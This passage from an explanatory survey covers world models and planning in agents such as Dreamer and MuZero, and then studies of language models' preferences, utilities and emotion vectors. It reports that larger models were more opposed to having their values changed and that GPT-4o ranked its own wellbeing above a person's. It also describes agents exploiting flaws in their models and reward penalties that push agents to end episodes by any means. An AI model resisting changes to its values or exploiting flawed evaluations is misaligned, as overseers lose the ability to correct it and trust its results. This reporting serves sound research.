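The world model compresses each image into a compact state and learns to predict the next state from the current one and an action. It also uses each state to predict the reward, the chance that the episode will continue, and the original image. Unlike MuZero's model, it therefore has to keep enough information to redraw the scene, including details such as clouds. When Hafner and colleagues removed different training signals, they found that Dreamer's success depends mainly on learning to redraw the image, and less on predicting rewards and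 values.

To practise, Dreamer starts from a situation it has really been in. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two continue in this way to produce a rollout of 16 steps. The critic then learns to predict a target for each step:

R = r + γc [ (1 − λ)v + λR′ ]

Here r is the predicted reward and c is the predicted chance that the episode continues. The bracket contains two estimates of what comes next, the critic's stored value v and the following step's target R′. R′ takes in the rest of the rollout, and λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gets. At the end of the rollout only the stored value is left, so the target there is v.

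Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, c is 1, v is 4, R′ is 6 and λ is 0.5. The bracket is then 5, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the episode had a 50% chance of continuing, c would be 0.5 and the target would be 1 + 0.45 × 5 = 3.25. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions whose targets were higher than the critic predicted.

DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so the critic's value estimate at the end of a 16-step imagined rollout still counts for about 95% of its full amount. A single rollout can't reach a goal hundreds of steps away, so the critic has to learn the goal's value over many rollouts, first for states near the goal and then for states further away.

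This training in imagination is a modern relative of Dyna, and resembles the way people seemed to train their stored values between choices. Dreamer would therefore pass a revaluation test only after time for more of this training. If the designers changed the rewards and retrained the reward predictor, the actor would at first behave as before. Further training in imagination could then change its behaviour without another step in the real game.

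### How survival gets its value

Dreamer can learn to avoid dying even if nobody rewards it for staying alive. Suppose a game pays a reward of 1 on every step and the discount factor is 0.99. If each step has the same chance c of being followed by another, the value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × c × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.99c)

If the game is certain to continue, c is 1 and the value is 1 / 0.01 = 100. If each step carries a 2% risk of ending the game, c is 0.98 and the value is 1 / 0.0298, or about 34. The reward on each step is the same, but the risk removes about two thirds of the value because the game may end before the agent collects later rewards.

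The agents that had to keep a body alive got their reward from bodily need, so danger to the body mattered to them directly. For Dreamer, survival is worth only as much as the rewards it makes possible. For example, if a shortcut gives a reward of 5 but has a 10% chance of killing the agent, and the safe route gives 1, the better choice depends on the value of the rest of the game. If that value is 100 and the discount factor is 0.99, the shortcut is worth 5 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 100 = 94.1 and the safe route 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the agent takes the safe route. If the rest of the game is worth only 20, the shortcut is worth 22.8 and the safe route 20.8, so the agent takes the shortcut.

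An agent can even come to prefer dying if each step gives a reward of −1 instead of +1. The value is then −100 when the agent is certain to continue and −34 when each step carries a 2% risk of death. Designers who penalise an agent for every second it takes may therefore teach it to end the game as quickly as possible, by any means.

A small error in the predicted risk changes the value a lot. An agent that predicts a 1% risk when the real risk is 2% estimates the value at 50 instead of 34.

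MuZero does not separately predict whether the game continues. Its search can continue past the end of a game, and training teaches the network to treat the finished game as a state that never changes. Death can still lower a move's value, but only because the network has learned that nothing more can be gained after death.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a hard test of both foresight and survival. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and, to get a diamond, has to collect a series of materials and tools, including wood, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 received rewards only for obtaining the 12 items in this series, and an episode ended after 30 minutes or when the player died.

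Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to play Minecraft ten times. In every run, it found diamonds at least once within 100 million steps, though not each time it played. It learned without human examples, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier program, VPT, had learned from recordings of people and used 720 processors for nine days. DreamerV3 had simplified controls that let it break blocks faster than in the normal game and craft an item with a single action.

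*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game itself during training. It learned first to predict the video, then to imitate the players, and finally to improve on them by practising inside its own predictions. It had to use a mouse and keyboard as a person does, including for crafting.

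| Item | Dreamer 4's success in 1,000 hour-long episodes |
|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | over 90% |
| Iron pickaxe | 29% |
| Diamond | 0.7% |

Finding a diamond in about seven episodes out of 1,000 is a low rate, but no earlier program had found one after learning only from recordings. A more informative comparison is with a program that imitated the same players, starting from a large model trained on images and text. It made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Practising in imagination improved Dreamer 4's results, most of all on the hardest items. Since the practice used no new experience, the gain had to come from the model's predictions and how the program scored them.

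To test the model separately, the researchers had a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside its predictions. The person completed 14 of them, compared with 5 in the best rival model they tested. But the model bases its predictions on only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

When the model had the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it gained at least 85% as much accuracy as when it had them for all the video. This matters because most internet video shows what happened but not which action caused it.

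*NashDreamer* (2026) extends the method to two-player games in which each player has hidden information. The program has to imagine what each player would see, so it needs predicted observations during practice as well as for its training signal. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) uses a different kind of model to practise Atari Boxing, starting from an actor that imitates recorded play. *Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, an earlier program that extends the method to real robots and keeps updating its model as it gathers new experience.

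Programs can also learn to play Minecraft without imagined practice. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (July 2026) presented a program that learned from internet video and can pursue goals it is first given when it starts to play.

### Errors that grow

A rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so one mistake can make all the later predictions wrong. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 85% of 16-step rollouts are free of mistakes, but only 37% of 100-step rollouts are.

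The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short and use stored values for the rest, as Dreamer does. Another is to carry out only the first step of a plan, observe the result, and plan again. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes planning on two levels. One model proposes a series of reachable states on the way to a goal, and a second finds the actions that lead from each state to the next. In navigation and manipulation tasks, this improved performance by 135% over planning with a single-level model.

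Dreamer 4 has to predict long, detailed video, and the usual method left subtle errors that built up from frame to frame. Its network therefore predicts each clean frame directly. Dreamer 4 also adds a little noise to the earlier frames before each prediction, so that the model doesn't depend on those frames being perfect.

### Plans that exploit mistakes

Errors are more dangerous when an agent is choosing between plans, because it tends to pick the plans that the model overrates. Suppose a safe path is worth 5, while a jump across a wide gap leads to a gem worth 10 but succeeds only 10% of the time. If the model was trained on few such jumps and gives this one a 90% chance, the agent values the jump at 9 and takes it, although it is really worth 1. This can happen even if most of the model's other predictions are excellent. A thorough search makes the problem worse, since it is more likely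 to find a plan that the model badly overrates.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem precisely. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable. If an agent can choose among its actions with any probabilities, then apart from trivial cases, every model that doesn't rank all policies correctly reverses at least one pair. This remains true if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

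Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how large they can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ (delta) be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states after any action. H is 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The model and the real world can then never disagree about two policies by more than ε (epsilon) on both sides, where

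ε = H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ)

The table shows what this means for a model with an error of 1%:

| Discount factor | H | Highest possible value | Largest possible reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The worst reversal is about 8% of the highest possible value with the shorter horizon and half of it with the longer one, so the same model can be safe for short-term plans but unsafe for long-term ones. These are worst cases, and a real model's errors may do much less harm. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), for example, a planning program predicted rewards close to those it got on one simulated control task, probably because it looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

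The effect of an error also depends on when the program plans. *Physical AI* points out that a program planning at the moment of choice uses a faulty prediction to pick its next action, while one that learns in imagination builds the fault into its policy and stored values. Both can happen in MuZero, because it also trains its network on the results of its searches.

### Keeping the agent where the model is reliable

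Some remedies discourage the agent from entering situations for which its model had little training data. One is to train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. In the example of the gap, five models trained on little evidence might put the jump's chance of success at 90%, 20%, 60%, 5% and 35%, and a cautious agent would not rely on the highest. A stricter method, MOReL, treats a step as leading to a state from which the agent can't recover if the models' predictions about that step are too uncertain.

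Dreamer 4 keeps its policy close to the behavior of the people in the recordings. Its predictions are most reliable for that behavior. MuZero's prior has a similar effect, although its purpose was to make the search more efficient.

Dreamer 4 also keeps the agent's aims from influencing its predictions. In some of its training, half the clips show players succeeding at a task. The program learns what to do from these clips, but its model learns what tends to happen only from an unselected sample. Otherwise it might predict that digging usually turns up diamonds. The model also isn't given the agent's task, so the goal of finding a diamond can't make one appear in the predicted video.

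An agent that always stays near familiar behaviour will miss better plans that nobody has tried, and a large penalty for uncertainty can make every new plan look bad. Where exploring is safe, some methods instead send the agent towards uncertain situations so that it can learn about them.

New experience is the most direct way to correct a model. If the agent tries a jump and falls, the next version of the model will give the jump a lower chance of success. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a method for robots that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the model. The model needs to keep learning as the policy improves, because a fixed model fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. Dreamer 4 can't correct its model this way while it learns from recordings alone, which may be one reason it has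 to stay close to human play.

### Must a capable agent have a model?

MuZero and Dreamer learn internal models because their designers gave them parts for doing so. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove mathematically that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model, even if nobody designed it to. They also show that an observer can recover the model from the agent's policy.

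An observer can infer an agent's model from its policy. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. To find out how often the agent expects this to happen, the observer lets it choose between two goals for its next ten presses, such as "the door opens at most twice" and "the door opens more than twice". If the true chance is 30%, a capable agent picks "more than twice", which has a 62% chance of coming true. If the choice is between "at most three times" and "more than three times", it picks "at most three times", which has a 65% chance. The switch between two and three shows that the agent's choices reflect a chance of about 30%. The observer can repeat this test with many actions and outcomes to reconstruct what the agent knows about which states follow from which.

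The proof assumes an agent that is good at many goals. A program that does only one thing, such as pressing the button whenever a light comes on, can do it perfectly without any information about the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that can't observe everything and to worlds that involve chance.

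"Contain" here means only that someone can extract the information from the agent, not that the agent uses it to imagine outcomes. In principle, an agent that looked up the best action for every goal and situation in a huge table would also contain a model in this sense, though it would predict nothing when it acted. The theorem therefore makes it likely that very general agents know what leads to what, but it doesn't show whether they plan with that knowledge when they choose an action.

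### Planning in a network trained without a model

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans at the moment of choice. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a program that plays Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The program learned by a model-free method. Nobody gave it a model or a search procedure, or trained it to predict the next position.

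The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read concepts relevant to planning from the network's activity, such as which way a box will move. Using the probes, they found plans forming inside the network. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses, so the researchers then changed the plans, and the program's behaviour changed too.

In the Sokoban program, the researchers could alter a particular plan without changing the rest of the network. Studies of rats at a fork still lack this kind of selective intervention.

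The program also solved puzzles better when it had extra time to compute before acting, and this benefit appeared at the same stage of training as the plans. A program that only looked up stored values should not improve with extra time. The program's method resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the goals, following several routes at once.

The evidence comes from one type of network in one puzzle, Sokoban. The network processes each position several times before moving, which may have made planning easier to learn, and shortsighted mistakes in Sokoban are unusually hard to recover from. Even so, the result shows that a model-free training method can produce an agent that plans, so knowing how an agent learned isn't enough to tell how it chooses its actions.

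## Language models judging situations described in words

A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. It usually receives a situation as text, so to judge the pond with crocodile tracks it has to combine concepts, much as the shopper combined sea bass with squash. It can write out what would follow from drinking and from leaving and then score each description, or it can just state which option is better. An answer given without written reasoning might come from a prediction the model makes internally, or from a direct score like the one Byrnes proposes for people.

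### Writing out the consequences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a program called WebDreamer that carries out tasks on websites. In one example, the program can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. It chooses in four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions and discards those that look irrelevant.
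2. For each remaining action, it describes in a few sentences how the page would change.
3. A language model rates each predicted result as completing the task (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0). The program repeats this several times and averages the ratings.
4. The program takes the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that appears, and starts again.

In the example, "Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8, which could be the average of five ratings of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The language model's knowledge of websites serves as the internal model, and the reward comes from the user's task. Imagining a click's result before making it is useful because some clicks, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo.

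The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed on three sets of web tasks. Dreamer-7B is a small model that Gu and colleagues trained on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their effects.

| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, small model before training | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
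| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Trying actions on the site and backtracking | 26.2 | not practical | not practical |

Some of these gains are small. On Mind2Web-Live, the best version of WebDreamer completed 26 tasks instead of 21. But training the small model to predict consequences improved its results on all three sets, which suggests that the quality of the predictions matters. WebDreamer was also much faster than backtracking. Shopping tasks in VisualWebArena took it about 3 minutes each, compared with 13 minutes for backtracking and 1.5 minutes for the program without simulation.

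Gu and colleagues also removed the simulation and had the language model rate each action directly. On the shopping tasks, this did only slightly better than acting without ratings and much worse than the full program.

WebDreamer did best when it simulated one step ahead, because errors build up over longer rollouts. When it simulated two or three steps, the language model tended to invent helpful actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option began to look promising.

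### Adding video to the words

A description of a kitchen may leave out something important, even though a description of a web page can omit most of its appearance. *PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a network that makes video. Given a scene and an action, the language model writes a timed description of what happens next, and the video network turns it into a clip of up to 20 seconds. If someone drops an egg onto a pillow, the language model usually predicts whether the egg breaks, and the video network generates the details of how it falls and bounces.

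The video can reveal problems that a short plan in words would miss. In one demonstration, a program had to cook pasta in a simulated kitchen it had never seen. When it tried to fill a pot in the crowded sink, the water ran into a frying pan. The program moved the pan aside, tried again, and cooked the pasta in 19 actions. The simulation was not fully consistent, though, since the stove had two burners at the start and four later.

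Other facts don't show up in a picture. In a second demonstration, a program had to get a ball out of a tube with a red cap and a blue cap. The researchers told PAN 2, but not the program, that the red cap was glued shut. In its first five simulated attempts, the program tried to get the ball out at the red end, partly because it misread one clip as showing that the cap had come off. On the sixth attempt, it removed the blue cap. The crucial information was in the text, so the program could have learned the same thing from a simulator that produced only words.

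To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 plans for household chores, each with three to six steps. PAN 2 simulated 75.1% of the steps correctly but got every step right in only 34.0% of its simulations, the highest rate among the six models they compared. When they removed the language model, the video network completed 8.7% of steps and no whole plans. When they kept the text but cut the video network's computation to a small fraction, the rate for whole plans also fell to zero.

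Faithful video therefore needs both parts, but that doesn't establish that a program makes better decisions with video than by reasoning in text alone. Chen and colleagues accept that the ideal test would measure whether decisions improve, and they use their scores as a substitute. The test also doesn't measure whether PAN 2 would show that a bad plan fails, because all 100 plans would work if someone carried them out properly.

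### Fitting utilities to choices

When a model only states preferences, researchers can collect many of them and look for a pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

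They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. A utility is a number for how strongly an agent favours an outcome. Because a model's answers vary, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the result into a probability. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1.5 and a cloud storage account has 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 1 / √1 = 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

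The utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the calculation, and did so better for larger models. No set of utilities would predict a model's choices well if those choices were unrelated to one another. The largest models chose in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less than 1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes that could predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity.

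### Do the utilities depend on predicted outcomes?

A consistent ranking could consist entirely of stored scores. Mazeika and colleagues made two tests that come closer to prediction.

One used lotteries. If the kayak has a utility of 1.5 and the storage account 0.5, a fifty-fifty chance of either should have a utility of

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

The researchers inferred each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with this average. The gap was smaller in more capable models. Some questions did not give the lottery's probabilities, so the model had to estimate them. For example, the value of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average value of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap was again smaller in more capable models, and its size had a correlation of −0.68 with the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

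Lotteries without stated probabilities are a better test of prediction, because a model can't just calculate the answer from numbers in the question. But a model can still pass without predicting who might win if it gives all the candidates similar utilities. For example, a model that generally favors Democrats might give every Democratic candidate a utility near 2, and the weighted average would then be near 2 whatever their chances.

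The other test used 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a start that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 2. Mazeika and colleagues chose the rewards for the endings that made each model's utilities fit this pattern best, then measured how close the fit was. The fit improved substantially with model size. It was much worse when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so choosing the best rewards did not guarantee a good fit.

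Larger models therefore value intermediate states roughly according to where those states usually lead. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is a sign of goal-directed planning. But people praise both hard work and promotion in their writing, so a model could also have stored a high value for each. A revaluation test would help separate the two explanations. Experimenters could tell a model that a promotion now means moving to a city it has consistently ranked low, then ask how it values working hard. A model that predicts outcomes should lower that value at once.

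### Changing the question

Some models tend to favour one letter, "A" or "B", whatever the options are. When GPT-4o had no clear preference it leaned towards "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. For example, a model that always answers "A" picks a kayak over another option only when the kayak is listed first, which is 50% of the time if both orders are asked equally often. Treating such answers as indifference made the utilities predict other choices much better. However, averaging the two orders would also remove a meaningless bias towards a letter, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model was expressing indifference.

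Wording mattered less in their tests. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced similar rankings throughout. But a more recent paper, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), finds that a model can be coherent about the economic content of its choices and still be affected by irrelevant features of the question. It also reports that training a model towards a chosen attitude to risk can make it less sensitive to those features.

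*Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas and let them answer that the two actions were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. With these options, the correlation between the models' stated values and their choices sometimes fell to near zero or became negative. Forcing a choice may therefore make weak preferences look stronger than they are.

### Working for a preferred outcome

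Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the choices that seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, made among policies and among groups whose lives might be saved. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three language models compared the work without access to the sponsor's promise. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the quality of the work could change at all.

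| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. Asking the models for more effort improved their work, so they were not already doing their best. Perhaps they scored the outcome but did not connect that score with the effort needed to bring the outcome about. They did worse work for harmful causes, which seems to show such a connection, but Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. Reluctance learned in training could lower the quality of their work even if they predicted no harm.

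Models' preferences seem to affect some of their actions. Zhou and Ackerman describe research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earns a donation, how long models persist at it depends on who will receive the donation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has 20 models choose between real tasks, rather than hypothetical outcomes, and then perform the one they choose. It finds preferences that many of the models share.

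A preference measured in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's earnings and to the environment when answering one-off questions than their play in strategic games implied. A fitted utility is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do until someone has tested it on the behaviour in question. This inconsistency doesn't show that models have no values, since people also say one thing and do another.

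### Where the values come from

Nobody wrote a language model's preferences into its program, as MuZero's programmers did with its reward for winning, and some of those preferences are probably unintended. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Human writing is one likely source of a language model's values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different developers have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain how learning to predict text could teach a model about value. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so representing how a character feels helps a model predict the next line of a story. When developers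 later train the model to play an assistant, it can use the same knowledge to determine how the assistant should behave.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) gives an example of this inheritance. The researchers trained a program to write text that a language model would rate as positively as possible. Although the model has no human body, one result describes the bodily pleasures of warm sunlight, the smell of fresh bread and the "feel of soft grass beneath bare feet".

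Later training also changes what a model values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes training 50 models to pick a particular word from a list. An internal signal of value responded most strongly to that word in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The training changed part of the models' internal scoring as well as their answers.

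None of these values clearly corresponds to a need. A language model can write about thirst and predict what a thirsty person would choose, but it has no water level that can fall. Sofroniew and colleagues expect models to also represent hunger and fatigue, but say assistants rarely express such states except when playing a role.

Some language models state preferences that resemble a wish to survive. GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. But these preferences are about hypothetical outcomes and could have come from human stories about people and machines. Unlike bodily needs, they don't grow stronger as some quantity inside the model runs low. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes defining a model's welfare by its goals instead of by any bodily need.

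### Emotion concepts and preferences

To find out how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues had it write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the main differences among these vectors correspond roughly to valence and arousal (how intense an emotion is).

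The researchers then asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

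To test for cause and effect, Sofroniew and colleagues used *steering*, adding a vector to the network's activations while it processes some of the text. Steering with the "blissful" vector as the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises the chance that the model picks an activity over an equally rated one from 50% to 77%.

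The steering results matter because reading emotions from a network's activity is weak evidence on its own. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averaging simple lists of numbers for the individual words in a passage can also identify its emotion, even when the passage never names it. For example, a man who has lost his job and his wife is easy to classify as desperate from the words used to describe him. Word averages can't explain why adding a vector changes the model's choices. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) addresses the similar worry that researchers may be detecting topic instead of valence. It reports that the effect reverses when a prompt's valence changes but its topic stays the same.

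*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that Claude's vectors change its output without the broad reorganisation that emotions cause in animals. Fear, for example, reorganises an animal's attention, motivation and speed of decision. Sofroniew and colleagues claim only that the model has "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion. They say these may work quite differently from human emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

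### Choosing between two meaningless zones

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) adapted a method from animal research in which an animal comes to prefer a place where it has been in a good state. They made a valence vector by comparing a model's activity on passages about states such as contentment and dread. The model then "visited" two zones with arbitrary names, such as K7 and M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered the model with the vector only during visits to one of the zones, then switched the steering off and asked it which zone to continue in.

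Models tended to choose the zone where the steering had been positive and avoid the one where it had been negative. This was partly because steering had changed what they wrote, and they could still read that text when they chose. Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write everything without steering, then process the finished text again while they steered it only during the passages about one zone. The text was now identical in every condition, and only the model's cache differed, which is the stored results of earlier processing that it uses to continue a text. The valence of the steering still shifted the choice, robustly in five of the seven models, and stronger steering shifted it more.

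The result is more informative about scoring than about prediction. The text didn't describe what would happen in either zone, so the model had no particular outcome to predict. It seems to have stored a value for the zone, as a model-free agent does. Steering had about the same effect on the model's choice when the passages described visits by someone called Maya, so the value was not tied to the model's own visits. Steering also affected the model's predictions of what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

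Berg and Kaiser then traced when this behaviour appeared during the training of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The valence pattern was already present after the model had learned to predict human text, but it had almost no effect on the model's choices. That effect arose mainly during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to make the preferred answer more likely. At least in this model, the representation of good and bad seems to have come from learning to predict human text, and later training seems to have connected it to choice.

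The researchers also steered the same model and gave it two tools, one to remove the steering and one to apply it. The model removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, half-strength negative steering on 21%, and positive steering on only 4–5%. It removed steering in random directions about 7% of the time, so it was not simply removing any disturbance. It did not apply positive steering to itself significantly more often than a model that had never been steered.

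Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a need, since the model acts to end a state that works like a bad one. But the researchers imposed that state, and it didn't measure anything the model lacked. Berg and Kaiser say their results leave open whether the model experiences anything. In one turn, the model wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and also used the tool to remove the negative steering. Training can shape such a denial, so it is poor evidence that the model feels nothing. Using the tool is no better evidence of feeling, because a learned link between the negative pattern and the tool would produce the same behaviour without any feeling.
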